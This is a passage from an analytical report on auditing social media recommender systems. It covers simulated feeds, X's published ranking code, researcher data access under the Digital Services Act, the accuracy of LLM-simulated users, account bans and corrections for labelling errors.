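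Both results can be true because the overall figure is a weighted average of the figures for the groups:

overall amplification = Σ c₉·a₉

Here a₉ is the amplification of a party's tweets among users in group g, and c₉ is that group's share of the party's impressions in the chronological feed. Suppose the ranked feed shows all users 50% more tweets from their own side and 30% fewer from the other. If right-wing users account for 90% of the right's chronological impressions, the right's overall amplification is 0.9 × 50% − 0.1 × 30%, or 42%. If left-wing users account for only 70% of the left's chronological impressions, the left's overall amplification is 26%. The right is then amplified more overall, even though the algorithm treats both sides the same way.

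Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that ranking by engagement "merely favors" content that matches users' own views. This slightly overstates the result, because far-left users also saw up to 102.4% more tweets from some far-right members. The researchers point out that these users and members share a hostility to elites, which they measured on a second scale. That may well explain the increase, but the far right still gained exposure among its opponents. The overall figure also remains the right one for measuring how much extra exposure each party gets, whatever the cause.

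Results also depend on whether an audit counts people or impressions. Twitter's experiment counted how many users saw at least one of a party's tweets. By that measure, the far-left party LFI lost 9.7% of its audience among far-left users, but its impressions among them rose by 34.4% because those who did see its tweets saw more of them.

### Inferring a recommender from what people do

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti chose the ranking rule themselves. In *Why am I seeing this?*, Guidotti, Patania and colleagues (2025) try to infer a platform's ranking rule from its users' actions, without any record of what the platform recommended.

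They start with several hypotheses, for instance that the platform recommends whatever is most popular or whatever similar users liked. For each hypothesis R, they simulate the recommendations and train a model to predict what users do after seeing them. They then calculate the model's loss on actions that it hasn't seen:

loss(R) = −Σ ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, R)

Here xᵢ is a pair of users and yᵢ records whether they interacted. A lower loss means that the hypothesis explains the data better. Suppose the first hypothesis gives three observed actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, and the second gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The losses are 1.83 and 2.81, so the data are about 2.7 times as likely under the first hypothesis.

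To test the method on data from a known recommender, the researchers used academic publishing as a stand-in for social media, with authors as the users and co-authorship as the interaction. They trained a model of how authors choose collaborators and combined it with each of three recommenders to generate synthetic data. The first recommended the most popular papers, the second recommended the most popular papers on the author's usual topics, and the third used a neural network for collaborative filtering. A fourth condition had no recommender.

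In most cases, the hypothesis that matched the true recommender had the lowest loss. The exceptions involved a recommender that drew on authors' future collaborations, which no real platform could do. Guidotti and colleagues describe the accuracy as high but give no figures. For some recommenders, they used the actual number of co-authors to correct poor predictions while generating the data, which makes the test less demanding.

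A live platform would be much harder, because tastes and recommendations can produce the same behaviour. If 80% of the videos people watch are about football, the platform may be showing 80% football to users with no preference, or 50% football to users who are four times as likely to choose a football video as any other. Both explanations predict the same viewing, so their losses on this figure would be equal. Differences between users or changes over time might distinguish them, but a record of what the platform showed would do so directly.

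The method can also only choose among the hypotheses it is given. An auditor might one day use it to learn whether a platform relies mainly on popularity or on similar users, but it won't show that the platform treats 16-year-olds differently unless one of the hypotheses says so.

### From the simulation to the live platform

Showing that a design works on a simulated platform is useful only if the real platform behaves similarly in the relevant respects. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti say they did not try to replicate Twitter's recommender. The simulation's overall amplification figures ranged from 11.8% to 107.8%, while those in Twitter's experiment all exceeded 100% and reached 153.1%.

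Even the effect of having few friends may not fully carry over to the real platform. The simulated feeds contained only posts from friends, so puppets with few friends soon ran out of alternatives. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes X's 2023 code as drawing about half of its roughly 1,500 candidate posts from accounts the user didn't follow. On X, a puppet with 20 friends would still have had hundreds of candidate posts from strangers.

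The simulation also has no feedback loop. It generates each day's timeline independently, so a like on Monday has no effect on Tuesday's feed. That is acceptable for comparing session lengths, but the simulation can't help researchers decide how long to run an audit of drift, like KInIT's 15-day audit of TikTok, because its feeds don't drift.

The donors are another source of error. They were volunteers who let researchers record their timelines through an add-on that worked only in desktop browsers, while the simulated users were a different group, politically active French accounts. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked that the simulated cases resembled the training data in features such as the age of the tweet, but two users with the same features might still react differently. The donated records also cover only tweets that Twitter displayed. If it rarely showed far-right tweets to left-wing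 volunteers, the records contain little evidence of how those volunteers would have reacted to them.

Finally, the data donations ended in January 2024, and X has since rebuilt its recommender around AI models. Even in 2023, X's published formula gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like, while the simulation ignored replies and weighted likes and retweets equally.

Live evidence from X doesn't fit the simulation's political result very well. Morosini and colleagues' left-leaning personas saw more right-leaning content in the algorithmic feed and about the same amount of left-leaning content, whereas ranking that only favoured each user's own side should have shown them more left-leaning posts. A 2026 study by Gauthier and colleagues, summarised by Nature Asia (2026), also found that X's algorithm showed people more conservative posts. The audits took place in different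 countries and years, and GPT-4o's odd behaviour may have affected the personas' feeds. Still, the simulation is best read as showing that an overall advantage for the right can arise without any built-in preference, not that this fully explains the pattern on X.

### What X's published code adds

X is a promising platform to simulate because it has published much of its ranking code. Li and Gao used the 2023 release to rebuild its ranker and calibrated the result on posts about the 2024 US election. The central formula is a weighted sum of predicted reactions:

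score = 13.5·P(reply) + 1.0·P(retweet) + 0.5·P(like) + …

Because the score is a sum, high chances of likes and retweets can make up for a low chance of a reply. A post with a 20% chance of a like, 5% of a retweet and 0.1% of a reply scores 0.164. One with chances of 5%, 1% and 0.9% scores 0.157, although it is nine times as likely to get a reply. Li and Gao argue that this helps posts linking to unreliable sites, which get more of their engagement from likes and retweets. In their simulation, changing the weights barely reduced this advantage or even increased it. Scaling down the scores of posts with few predicted replies and quotes reduced the advantage substantially.

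The result held in 46 robustness checks, but these all used the simulation, so they can't show how closely it resembles X. Li and Gao took the formula from the published code but had to reconstruct the users and the predictions. Only X can alter the live ranker, so an outsider could test this change to the formula only in a simulation.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined how much the September 2025 version of the code reveals. Because the code has about 615,000 lines, they began with the finished timeline and traced each decision back to the data and models behind it. They found 13 points where running code depends on something X had not released. The table lists some of these points and their consequences for anyone simulating X.

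| What the code shows | What is missing | What a simulation has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| A model predicts 15 kinds of engagement | The trained model | How users will react to each post |
| The score is a weighted sum of the predictions | The real values of 30 weights, all set to 0 in the code | Which reactions count most |
| Filters can remove posts that X's language model, Grok, labels as spam, violent, gory or adult | The prompts, the label definitions and whether the filters are on | Which posts disappear |
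| The author's paid verification is an input to the model | How the model uses it | Whether paying increases reach |
| Some "evergreen" posts can get extra routes into the feed | How X selects them, and whether the routes are active | Which posts get extra exposure |

The release also contains code that no longer runs. In 2023, X multiplied the scores of authors with a paid checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everybody else. These boosts have since disappeared or remain only in unused code. A simulation built from every file in the release could therefore include rules that X has abandoned. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to settings in unused files and avoided this mistake only by checking which parts of the code the live feed could reach.

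X published a separate, rewritten version in January 2026. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* reports that this version left out the weights "for security reasons", along with any information about the training data. In July, Elon Musk promised to publish all of X's code after a security review and to invite outsiders to check that the live system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). X released ranking and filtering code in August, Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub*. Li and Gao note that the value of a reply fell from 13.5 to 5.0 in the ranking weights X published that month.

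These weights fill one of the gaps that Bekavac and Mayer found in the older code. But they only set how much a predicted like counts, and a simulation also needs the trained model that makes the prediction. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a commentary from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that any preferences for particular content now lie inside this model instead of in rules people can read.

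Platforms also adjust the weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* observed in 2023. Mick, an X user who follows the code updates, lists five values for the "not interested" penalty between August and December 2026 in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, rising from 43.2 to 55.72. If his reading is correct, a simulation built in August would have been using a penalty about 22% too small by December. With regular releases, auditors can correct this and rerun an old audit design on each new version of the formula.

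### Data access under Article 40

Most platforms publish no code for outsiders to work from. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to the non-public data they need to study systemic risks, such as harm to minors or to elections. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, one of which concerned researchers' access to data.

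It is less clear whether the right extends to code. Article 40(4) neither mentions source code nor rules it out, and Bekavac and Mayer (November 2026) say only that access may extend to it. Regulators have stronger powers, because Article 40(3) lets them require a platform to explain how its recommender works.

To improve a simulated platform, researchers could request records of what a random sample of users saw, in what order, and what they did next. These records may be more useful than code, since the code X released in 2025 reveals little without the trained model and the settings. Random sampling would remove the bias from relying on volunteers, and recent records would replace old data. Researchers could also follow the same users for several weeks to learn how feeds and behaviour change together. If the records included posts the platform considered but didn't show, with their scores,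 researchers could compare the simulated ranking with the real one directly.

A platform could answer some questions without revealing its model or any user's history. Bekavac and Mayer suggest asking X for the scores of matched posts with the author's verification switched on and off, to find out whether paying for a checkmark increases reach. Comparing a thousand such pairs would show how much verification changes the ranker's scores without the need for sock puppets, provided X scored the posts with the model it was actually using.

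## Checking that a synthetic audit measures what it claims

Rehearsing an audit on a simulated platform can expose a weak design, but a well-designed live audit can still fail in three ways. The simulated users may not behave enough like people for the question being asked, the platform may not register their actions or respond as it would to a person, and the auditor may mislabel the recorded content. If an audit finds that YouTube shows 20-year-olds more antivaccine videos than 60-year-olds, any of these failures could have created the difference or hidden a larger one.

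### Single actions, sessions and populations

Researchers can compare simulated users with real ones at three levels. For single actions, they check whether the simulator likes the videos that a particular person liked. For sessions, they compare totals and patterns, such as how many videos the user likes in an hour. For populations, they check whether simulated users differ from one another as much as real ones do.

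A simulator can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose every real user sees 100 cooking videos and 100 football videos in a session. Half the users are cooking fans, who like 20 of the cooking videos and nothing else, and the other half are football fans, who like 20 of the football videos and nothing else. The table compares these users with three simulators, the last of which produces realistic fans but pairs every cooking fan with a football fan.

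| | Single actions predicted correctly | Likes per session | Share of all likes that go to cooking | Users who like only one topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | – | 20 | 50% | All |
| Never likes anything | 90% | 0 | – | None |
| Likes one video in ten at random | 82% | 20 on average | 50% | Almost none |
| Realistic fans, paired with the wrong people | 80% | 20 | 50% | All |

The simulator that never likes anything predicts single actions best because people ignore most of what they see. The mispaired fans predict single actions worst, but they would make the best synthetic population, since an auditor studying how feeds vary doesn't need to match each account to a particular person. The random liker gets both averages right, but its accounts' likes wouldn't show the platform any particular interest.

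Errors in watch time can also cancel out. If a simulator watches one video for 20 seconds too long and the next for 20 seconds too little, its session total is still right. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) therefore scores its simulator separately on individual videos and on whole sessions.

### Language models against logged behaviour

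Prompted language models have done badly at predicting what a particular person does next. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) tested several on 31,865 real online shopping sessions, and they correctly predicted only 11.86% of the 230,965 actions. Earlier studies had mostly measured whether people found the simulated behaviour believable, which is a much easier test. Training the models on real clicks improved the results considerably.

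Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, used logs from Kuaishou, the Chinese video platform. The logs cover 2.12 million interactions by 200 users over three months in late 2025. Each model received a user's profile and history along with a new item, such as a video or a product, and had to predict what the user did with it. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored only 44.55 overall.

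For yes-or-no actions such as likes and shares, most models had an F1 score of no more than 40%. This measure combines precision (the share of predicted likes that were real) with recall (the share of real likes that the model predicted):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a person likes 5 videos out of 100, and the model predicts 20 likes, 4 of them correctly. Its precision is 20%, its recall is 80% and its F1 score is 32%. A model that never predicts a like would be 95% accurate but have an F1 score of zero, so F1 avoids the main problem with plain accuracy.

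The models systematically overestimated how often people act and made different users too similar and too positive. Overactive accounts give a platform more data for personalisation than real users would, and if the accounts are too similar, running more of them adds little coverage. Newer models may do better, although giving the tested models more than about 32,000 tokens of context did not reliably help. The benchmark may be easier for the models than an audit of vulnerable users would be, because Chen, Xu and colleagues grouped users by behaviour and picked the most typical one from each group.

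Their comparison of changing interests is less convincing. From one day to the next, the mix of topics changed by an average of 0.63 for real users and 0.17 for synthetic ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the synthetic data came from LoCoMo, a collection of invented long-running conversations, so the gap is weak evidence of how a simulated user would browse a feed.

Watch time matters more than likes for an audit of TikTok, but models also have trouble predicting it. Zhao and colleagues tested their two simulated viewers only on watch time because other actions were too rare. Before training, the model was off by an average of 6.7 seconds per video for one viewer and 19.1 seconds for the other. Its relative errors were equivalent to every prediction being too long or too short by a factor of about four for the first viewer and about five for the second.

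The choice of model also affects how a synthetic user watches videos. In *Benchmarking Living-Screen-Native GUI Agents on Short-Video Platforms* (2026), people usually glanced at a video first and watched for longer only if it seemed worthwhile. Four agents doing tasks that required understanding videos watched between 5.7% and 31.7% of videos almost to the end, depending on the model. Two audits with the same persona but different models could therefore train a feed differently.

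Some benchmarks can't test the most common decision on a feed, which is to do nothing. *PsyMemBehav* (2026) draws on 5.57 million actions by 5,862 real users of Reddit, Bluesky and Twitter, and scores individuals and groups separately. Its 27-billion-parameter model came first on 11 of 12 individual measures and had the lowest group-level error, 0.081. However, the data contain only occasions when a user did something, so a simulator could score well and still reply to every post it saw.

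A simulated user and a real one can disagree for reasons other than a fault in the model. In *Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) have people and agents play the same persona, then look for the source of each mismatch. The persona may be ambiguous, the task may leave too much open, the person may have interpreted the role differently, or the model's output may have varied by chance. The researchers treat a single comparison of this kind as a way to find faults, not as statistical validation.

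### The case for simulated users

Defenders of simulation argue that it doesn't have to predict individuals to be useful. *PUB* (2025) simulates users with personality traits, and various recommendation algorithms showed similar performance trends on its activity logs and on real data. This population-level result is enough for a researcher who only wants to know which algorithm does better. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) paired real customers of an Amazon shopping assistant with simulated "digital twins" and found that the twins approximated human behaviour meaningfully, but with important gaps.

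*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) is an ambitious recent defence of testing with synthetic users. The researchers wanted to find out cheaply which changes to a feed would get people to engage with more news, before testing any of them on people. Each GPT-4o-mini agent saw 20 feeds of 40 real Twitter posts and could like, comment, repost or follow. The researchers added news posts to some feeds, moved the added posts to the top in others, and in another group made them appear to come from celebrities.

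| Feed | News actions per feed | News as a share of all actions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.027 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 0.227 | 7.6% |
| Four news posts added | 0.363 | 12.0% |
| Two added, attributed to celebrities | 0.347 | 15.0% |
| Two added, near the top | 1.618 | 40.8% |

They compared the effect of adding news with an earlier experiment on people by Yu and colleagues. Because the two studies used different amounts of news, they calculated an efficiency:

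efficiency = rise in news's share of engagement / rise in news's share of the feed

The effects had the same direction and similar efficiencies, but this comparison could hardly distinguish a realistic agent from a random one. A user who engaged with posts at random would have an efficiency of 1, and the shares in the table imply efficiencies of about 1.3 for two added posts and 1.1 for four.

The large effect of moving news to the top is more interesting, but Li and colleagues did not compare it with human data. People pay more attention to the top of a feed, but GPT-4o-mini read all 40 posts in one prompt and may respond to their order quite differently from a person.

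The researchers also dropped the 1,165 of their 15,000 agents that never acted, although many real users never like or post anything. If the five groups started out equal, this removed 18% of the agents with unchanged feeds but only 4 to 6% of the others. Dropping silent agents raises a group's average activity, and it probably raised the unchanged group's most, so the true effects on the agents were probably somewhat larger than reported. Li and colleagues recommend using simulations to narrow the options before an experiment on people, not to replace it, and their evidence supports that use.

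Simulated users can be even less realistic if an audit only has to detect whether the platform responds to declared age, but they need to pass the session and population tests if it estimates what people actually watch.

### What the platform recorded

Realistic bot behaviour doesn't help an audit if the platform doesn't register it. After their TikTok replication, Mosnar and colleagues used European data protection law to request the records TikTok held on their bots. The watch history matched the bots' activity almost exactly, but most accounts' likes and follows were missing.

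Bot detection probably doesn't explain the gap, because ordinary accounts that used only TikTok's website had it too, while likes and follows made in the mobile app appeared as expected. Whatever the cause, the finding that likes and follows had little effect is hard to interpret, because TikTok may give them little weight or may never have received them.

The records don't show whether TikTok used the likes, because it could store a like without using it, or use one without listing it in the records it gives to users. Accounts that liked videos with certain hashtags eventually received more videos with those hashtags, which would be surprising if TikTok had ignored every like. But only a few accounts did this, so the increase may have been due to chance.

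An auditor can reduce the uncertainty with a positive control, an account whose behaviour ought to change the feed. To test likes, for example, one account could like every cooking video while a matched account watches the same kinds of video for just as long without liking any. If their feeds don't diverge, the auditor shouldn't conclude anything from finding no effect of likes elsewhere in the audit. *The DSA's Blind Spot* also used the website, but it was less exposed to this problem because its accounts watched matching videos to the end as well as liking them.

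### Suspended accounts

TikTok banned five of the replication's bots towards the end of the audit and 15 more after it had finished. The published scenarios needed 42 accounts, so if all 20 banned bots were among these, TikTok banned nearly half. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the team could not run the audit. Mosnar and colleagues also found that some proxy servers were not in the country the provider had stated, which would undermine a comparison between countries even without the bans.

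Losing accounts at random only makes the results less precise. But if a platform suspends the accounts with the most extreme feeds among those registered as 16-year-olds, and none of those registered as adults, the remaining accounts will make the platform look safer for teenagers than it is.

Auditors should therefore compare account losses between groups. Morosini and colleagues did this for the 826 accounts that completed registration on X. Half were active for at most 12 of the study's 24 days, but the average in each of the four conditions was between 12.8 and 13.4 days, and the differences were not statistically significant.

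They did not apply the same test to the 294 accounts that failed at registration, arguing that these could not bias the results because all accounts with the same persona and condition were interchangeable. But the accounts had different names and internet addresses, and X may have let through only those it trusted. Of the 280 accounts planned for each condition, 219 survived in the baseline group and 191 in the group with a changed location. Differences this large between the four groups would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so they are not strong evidence of a problem, but are a reason to be more careful with the location results.

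### New accounts and suspected bots

A new account is suitable for finding out what a platform shows a teenager who has just joined, but less so for studying people who have used the platform for years. *The DSA's Blind Spot* and Morosini and colleagues both list their reliance on new accounts as a limitation.

The results on X show how much the first few days can matter. On the accounts' first day, left-leaning posts had a 21.7% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one, which was statistically significant. Over the first week, the gap was 6.2% and no longer significant. The advantage of authors with many followers shrank from 14.5% to 3.3%. An audit that stopped after a day would have reported two effects that largely disappeared within a week. The estimates then stayed about the same for the rest of the study, but these estimates can't show how X treats an account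 with five years of history.

Platforms may also treat accounts differently if they suspect automation. KInIT's *Hidden struggles of auditing social platforms* describes the shadow ban, in which a platform hides a user's posts and reactions from other people without notifying the user, who can apparently still browse and interact as normal. If a recommender also ignored a suspected bot's activity, the bot's feed would stay generic, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the platform barely personalises.

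A platform could deliberately show suspected test accounts a cleaner feed. Neither Mosnar and colleagues nor Morosini and colleagues report evidence of this, but their methods could hardly rule it out, because every account they compared was a test account. Comparing two groups of bots doesn't solve the problem. If the platform responds half as strongly to the age and behaviour of accounts it suspects, the audit will measure only half the difference between age groups.

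Auditors can check the bots' feeds against data donated by real users. If new users with habits similar to the bots' see harmful content much more often than the bots do, the auditor has reason to doubt the bots' feeds. Regulators and the auditors appointed under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act could also ask the platform whether it had flagged the bot accounts and how that affected them.

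### Checking the labels by hand

Labels are usually easier to check than behaviour because the auditor can ask people to classify a sample of the recorded videos. KInIT does this after an audit and improves the model or the prompt if accuracy falls below a threshold such as 90%.

For *The DSA's Blind Spot*, the researchers sampled up to five videos from each account for each of the model's four labels: formal advertisement, disclosed advertisement, undisclosed advertisement and no advertisement. After they dropped the politics accounts, 113 videos remained. One researcher judged the model's label correct for 102 of them, and the other for 100. The first researcher judged the model's topic for the advertisement correct in 74 of 78 cases, and the second in 63 of 74. They disagreed mainly about fashion, which one of them was more willing to count as beauty.

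The model falls just short of 90% accuracy by the second researcher's count. The sample is too small for this shortfall to mean much, since the 95% confidence interval around the first researcher's figure runs from about 83% to 94%. A bigger problem is that accuracy is a poor standard for rare content. If 10% of videos contain advertisements, a model that never detects one is 90% accurate.

The researchers found that errors were spread about equally between the labels and concluded that there was no systematic bias. That would follow if all the labels were equally common, as they roughly were in the sample. In the full data, however, the model labelled 1,346 videos as advertisements and 5,749 as something else. If 5% of the labels in each group were wrong, the model would have mislabelled 67 videos as advertisements and missed 287 real ones. The true share of advertisements would then be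 22%, rather than the 19% calculated from the model's labels.

Labelling errors matter most for the formal advertisements shown to minors, because there were so few. The gaming minor saw seven, and three were labelled as matching its interest. If one of those three labels were wrong, the matching share would fall from 43% to 29%.

### Correcting a recorded rate

To correct for labelling errors, an auditor needs two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of harmful videos that the model labels as harmful, and specificity is the share of harmless videos that it labels as harmless. If p is the true rate of harmful videos, the audit will record:

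recorded rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

If 10% of videos are harmful and the model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the measured rate is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 13.5%. The model misses one harmful video in ten, but there are so many more harmless videos that its false alarms outnumber its misses. It is 94.5% accurate and would pass a 90% accuracy threshold, yet it overstates the share of harmful videos by about a third.

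Solving the equation for p gives the correction:

p = (recorded rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.135 − 0.05) / 0.85, which brings the estimate back to 10%.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of the estimates that go into it. An estimate of specificity from 100 harmless videos would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The corrected rate would be 7.8% with a specificity of 93%, and 12.1% with a specificity of 97%. For very rare content, the formula can even give a negative rate, which means false alarms alone could account for everything the audit recorded.

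A sample chosen by the model's labels, like the one in the advertising audit, doesn't give sensitivity and specificity directly. It shows how often each label is right. In the example, 66.7% of the videos labelled harmful really are harmful, as are 1.2% of those labelled harmless. The auditor can weight these figures by how common each label is in the whole feed:

0.135 × 66.7% + 0.865 × 1.2% ≈ 10%

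### When comparisons stay biased

If sensitivity and specificity are the same for two groups, labelling errors shrink the difference between them but don't reverse it. With the same model, true rates of 10% and 20% become recorded rates of 13.5% and 22%. The gap falls from 10 points to 8.5, and dividing the recorded gap by 0.85 gives the true one.

Labelling errors can distort ratios more, particularly for rare content, and can hide an effect as well as exaggerate it. Morosini and colleagues found that toxic posts made up 3.9% of the chronological feed on X, and that their share of the algorithmic feed was 39% larger. If the classifier had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, the true shares would be about 2.2% and 3.9%, which makes the algorithmic share about 80% larger.

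The correction fails when the error rates differ between groups and the auditor assumes they are the same. Suppose 10% of videos are harmful in both teenagers' and adults' feeds, and the model's sensitivity is 90% for both. Specificity is 95% for adults but only 90% for teenagers, because the model misclassifies some teenage slang as talk of self-harm. The audit records 13.5% for adults and 18% for teenagers, although the true rates are equal. If the auditor corrects both with the average specificity of 92.5%, the estimates become 7.3% and 12.7%, and the false gap grows from 4.5 points to about 5.5.

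The same thing can happen when the auditor compares types of content. Morosini and colleagues checked their classifier's political labels against 200 posts they had labelled by hand. If those posts had the same political mix as the chronological feed, only about 13 were left-leaning and 30 right-leaning, too few to show whether the classifier recognised both equally well.

Auditors need to check labels separately in each group and use each group's own error rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between specificities of 90% and 95%, they need about 430 hand-labelled harmless videos per group. The 113 videos in the advertising audit, split between minors and adults, were enough to catch gross errors but not a difference of that size.
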